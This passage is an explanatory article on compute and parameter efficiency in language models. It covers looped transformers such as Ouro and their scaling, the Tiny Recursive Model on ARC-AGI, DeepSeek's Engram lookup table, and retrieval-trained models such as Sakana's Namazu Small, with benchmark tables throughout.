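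The best way to spend test-time compute also depends on what is scarce. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting in a 32-billion-parameter model. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy on MATH-500, but voting could be 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) argues more broadly that most methods minimise computation instead of the cost of the whole system.

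### Using the same layers again

An ordinary transformer passes data through each layer once per token. A looped transformer sends the output of a block of layers back through the same block, so it applies as many layers of computation as a deeper network without more parameters. Looping barely lengthens the model's description, since the number of loops takes only a few bits to specify, but each pass adds to the running time.

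Zhu and colleagues built two looped models, called Ouro. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and normally runs the input through them four times, which takes as much computation as 96 separate layers. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters in 48 layers, which the researchers made by duplicating the 24 layers and training further. After each pass, a small part of the network called an exit gate estimates whether to stop, so the model can spend fewer passes on easy tokens.

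The table compares both models, before fine-tuning for reasoning, with ordinary Qwen3 models about three times their size.

| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| BBH (hard reasoning problems) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
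| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The looped Ouro models come close to the Qwen3 models overall and are far ahead on MATH-500. But four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as one pass through an ordinary model with 5.6 billion, so looping saves memory rather than computation. Ouro trained on fewer tokens than Qwen3 (7.7 trillion against 36 trillion), but its later training stages used selected high-quality data, which may explain part of its lead in maths.

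Running the smaller Ouro model with only one pass lowers its MMLU score from 67 to 41. This 26-point drop exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model's developers designed it to use four passes. Ordinary Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 1.7 billion parameters scored 61 and 62 on the same test, so Ouro's advantage over a normal model of similar size is closer to 5 points.

Adding passes beyond the number used in training makes the models worse. With eight passes, the smaller model's MMLU score fell to 64. The reasoning version of the larger model solved 76% of OlympiadBench problems with four passes and 39% with eight. *Parcae* (2026), which introduces a more stable looped design, reports that the benefit of extra passes at test time levels off exponentially.

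### Does looping store more facts?

Looping could help either because the same parameters hold more information or because the model makes better use of what they hold. Zhu and colleagues tested the first possibility by repeating an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 invented people, showing them each biography 1,000 times. Models that made four passes through their layers stored about 2 bits per parameter, as did models that made one.

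To test how well the models use what they have stored, the researchers trained them on arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. For example, $(5 \times 7) + 4 = 39$, so the answer is 16. The models had to answer without writing intermediate steps. The facts they need fit in small tables for each operation, but a long expression requires combining many of these facts in the right order. The table shows accuracy on expressions with 24 operations, for models trained on expressions of up to that length.

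| Separate layers | Accuracy with one pass | Passes in the looped model | Accuracy when looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 6 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 4 | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 2 | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | – | – |

All the looped models do as much computation as the ordinary 12-layer model, yet the one that stores only three layers is far more accurate. This may be because the task repeats the same operation at every level of the expression, so a looped model can learn it once, while an ordinary model has to learn it separately in different layers. Looped models also needed fewer examples to answer questions that chain three facts, such as who taught the teacher of someone's instructor.

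More passes through the same parameters did not affect how much the models stored, but made a large difference to how well they combined what they had stored. The models are small and the tasks suit repetition, but the results separate facts from skills unusually clearly.

### How much is one pass worth?

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how many extra parameters extra passes through the same layers are worth. They trained 116 models, each running 20 layers per token. The ordinary models had 20 separate layers. The looped models had two layers at the start, two at the end, and a shared block in between that ran two, four or eight times. With four passes, the block had four layers, so the model had only 8 separate layers.

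The researchers replaced the parameter count in Chinchilla's formula with an effective count,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}},$$

where $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number of parameters in the shared block, $N_{\text{once}}$ the number outside it, and $r$ the number of passes. If $\varphi$ were 1, each pass would be worth as much as a new set of layers. If it were 0, extra passes would be worthless. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

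Running the shared block four times makes it equivalent to a block with $4^{0.46}$, or about 1.9, times as many parameters, but takes four times the computation. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters has the same loss as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. With the same training computation, the basic looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones at every budget, and the gap persisted in a test with about 20 times as much computation.

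The exponent depends on the design. Carrying information between passes along two parallel paths raised it to 0.65. A common shortcut, which trains the network only on the last few passes, lowered it to 0.38. The shortcut still reduced the loss, because it freed computation for training on more text.

At $\varphi = 0.46$, looping all of Ouro's layers four times would make the 1.4-billion-parameter model equivalent to one with about 2.6 billion, and the 2.6-billion model equivalent to one with 4.9 billion. *Parcae* reports looped models that match the quality of ordinary ones up to twice their size. Both gains are smaller than the threefold advantage suggested by Ouro's best comparisons with Qwen3. Ouro's training data may explain the difference, or looping may help reasoning more than the loss indicates.

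Earlier comparisons that Schwethelm and colleagues cite support the latter explanation. In those comparisons, looped models had a higher loss and recalled fewer facts than ordinary models using the same amount of computation, but matched or beat them on reasoning. In their own experiments, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of model on maths and simple reasoning tasks, so they consider the question unresolved.

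### Seven million parameters on ARC puzzles

The most extreme example of reuse is the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only two layers and about 7 million parameters, trained to solve puzzles (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*). It produces a whole grid at once instead of writing text, so it is not a language model.

The network keeps three things in memory: the question, its current answer, and a set of working numbers that act as a scratchpad. It proceeds as follows:

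1. It updates the scratchpad six times, using the question, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
2. It uses the scratchpad to update the answer.
3. It carries out steps 1 and 2 three times in all.
4. It repeats the whole process up to 16 times, starting each time from the latest answer and scratchpad.

The network has only two layers, but it reuses them, so a full run passes data through $2 \times 7 \times 3 \times 16 = 672$ layers. On a set of very hard sudokus, a version with 5 million parameters trained on 1,000 puzzles and solved 87% of 423,000 new ones. A version with twice as many layers and fewer scratchpad updates solved 80%. With so few training examples, a larger network may memorise more of them.

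ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Tiny Recursive Model solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vastly larger general model, scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the Tiny Recursive Model as the winner of the benchmark organisers' paper award, though large models have since done far better on the puzzles.

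The comparison with general models is less favourable to the tiny model than it looks. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes the model as having 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings", which are extra numbers trained for each puzzle and left out of the headline count. The model also trains from scratch on the competition's own tasks, whereas a general language model can attempt a new puzzle immediately, using the examples in its prompt.

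*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examines a public version of the model that solved 40% of 400 puzzles. Each puzzle has an identifier that selects its embedding. When the researchers replaced the identifier with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero, even though the grids were the same. They suggest that each embedding may act as a key to a stored program for one puzzle, which the small network then runs. If so, much of the system's information about a puzzle is in the embedding, and a new puzzle would need its own round of training.

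The model scored 40% by voting across its answers to 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted copies of each puzzle. With one copy, it solved 29%. Accuracy was already 38% after the first of the model's four recursion steps, so further looping added little. Roye-Azar and colleagues tested only this version, and repeated steps may still help during training. On the sudokus, though, cutting the number of layer passes lowered accuracy from 87% to 74%.

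The Tiny Recursive Model is good evidence that a narrow reasoning skill can fit in very few parameters, but it provides little evidence about how small a general model could be.

### A lookup table inside the network

Lookup, unlike computation, can supply a fact that the model has never stored. One approach gives the network a large table of trained numbers and has it read only a few rows for each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such table, Engram, developed at DeepSeek and Peking University.

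For each token, Engram uses fixed formulas called hash functions to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers in a table. Different phrases can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length and combines the results. A gate then compares the retrieved numbers with the context and reduces their influence if they don't fit. After "Princess of Wales", the network can fetch information about the phrase directly, while an ordinary language model may need several layers to work out from the separate words that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person.

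To test the idea, the researchers started with a mixture-of-experts model with 26.7 billion parameters. They reduced the experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for a lookup table with 5.7 billion parameters. They then trained a larger version with an 18.5-billion-parameter table. All three models used 3.8 billion active parameters and trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

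| Test | No table, 26.7 billion | Table, 26.7 billion | Larger table, 39.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

At the same total size, the table improved reasoning more than factual recall. This makes sense because exchanging experts for table rows doesn't give the model more parameters in which to store facts. Cheng and colleagues think the table handles the recognition of common phrases that early layers would otherwise do, leaving more of the network free for reasoning. In support of this, they found that the fifth layer's output resembled that of about the twelfth layer in the model without a table.

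The researchers also switched off the table in the finished model. Scores fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level on factual tests, but only to between 81% and 93% on reading-comprehension tests. Some of the loss may come from disrupting a model that had never trained without its table, but that alone wouldn't explain why factual recall fell so much more than reading comprehension.

A lookup table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller experiments, the best models had 20% to 25% of their inactive parameters in the table and the rest in the experts. When the table's share was larger, the loss rose again because too few parameters remained for processing that depends on context.

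### Searching instead of remembering

Retrieval keeps facts outside the network. A program searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it.

How much size matters can depend on whether a model can search. A model that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in November 2026 illustrates this. *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) describes the model, which has 30 billion parameters. Sakana AI built it by further training the pretrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which is the same size, with an emphasis on web research and reading long documents. Sakana AI compared the result with NVIDIA's finished version of Nano and with Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

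| Test | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | Namazu Small (30 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 29.3 | 73.5 | 36.1 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 70.7 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| SealQA (web research) | 37.3 | 43.4 | 50.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (recall) | 9.1 | 6.8 | 18.1 |
| Japanese SimpleQA (recall) | 9.2 | 8.0 | 24.9 |

Namazu Small scored twice as high as the 120-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp but less than half as high on SimpleQA Verified, which tests what a model can answer from memory. Its training greatly improved its web research but left it slightly worse than Nano at recall. Sakana AI acknowledges that performance on tasks without outside information did not improve much.

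The comparison doesn't show that size is irrelevant to search. Nemotron 3 Super did not have Sakana's training and might have scored higher with it. Namazu Small also beat it on only five of the nine web-search tests, and two of those wins were by 0.3 points or less.

Namazu Small scored lower on seven of the eight knowledge tests. The exception was AA-Omniscience, where it scored 44.8 against 32.5. That test has other measures besides accuracy, and the company did not specify in its table which measure it used, so the higher score may not reflect greater factual knowledge.

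### Are the bits gone or only moved?

Neither Engram nor retrieval removes the need to store facts. In the earlier example of a secret list of a million coin tosses, a short program can report every toss correctly if it can read the list, but the program and the list together still take about a million bits. Engram and retrieval only affect whether people count the stored bits as part of the model.

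Engram's table consists of trained parameters, so the total parameter count should include it. The active parameter count does not, because the model reads only a few rows per token. The table can also be kept outside the graphics card's expensive memory, because the row numbers depend only on the text and the computer can work out in advance which rows it will need. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to models with 4 billion and 8 billion, kept it in the computer's ordinary memory, and lost less than 3% of the speed. This test measured speed, not capability. Someone who counted only the parameters on the graphics card would describe a system of 104 billion parameters as a 4-billion-parameter model. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) calls the design "storage-intensive yet compute-sparse" and considers moving such tables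 into a shared pool of memory.

A model with retrieval can look up facts in documents, which its parameter count doesn't include. This can save a good deal of storage. A founding year takes 9 bits in a compact list, but 4.5 parameters, or 72 bits, in a network that stores 2 bits of fact in each 16-bit parameter. Neither figure includes the names needed to find the right year, and ordinary web pages are much less compact than a list. But many models can share one collection of documents, and people can correct it without retraining any of them.

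A model still needs the skill to use an external store of information. Nemotron 3 Nano and Namazu Small have the same number of parameters and come from the same pretrained model, yet one scored 29.3 on BrowseComp and the other 73.5. A model must also detect when it needs to look something up. A programmer who has never heard of a tool is unlikely to search for its manual, and a small model with no record of most tools may have the same difficulty.
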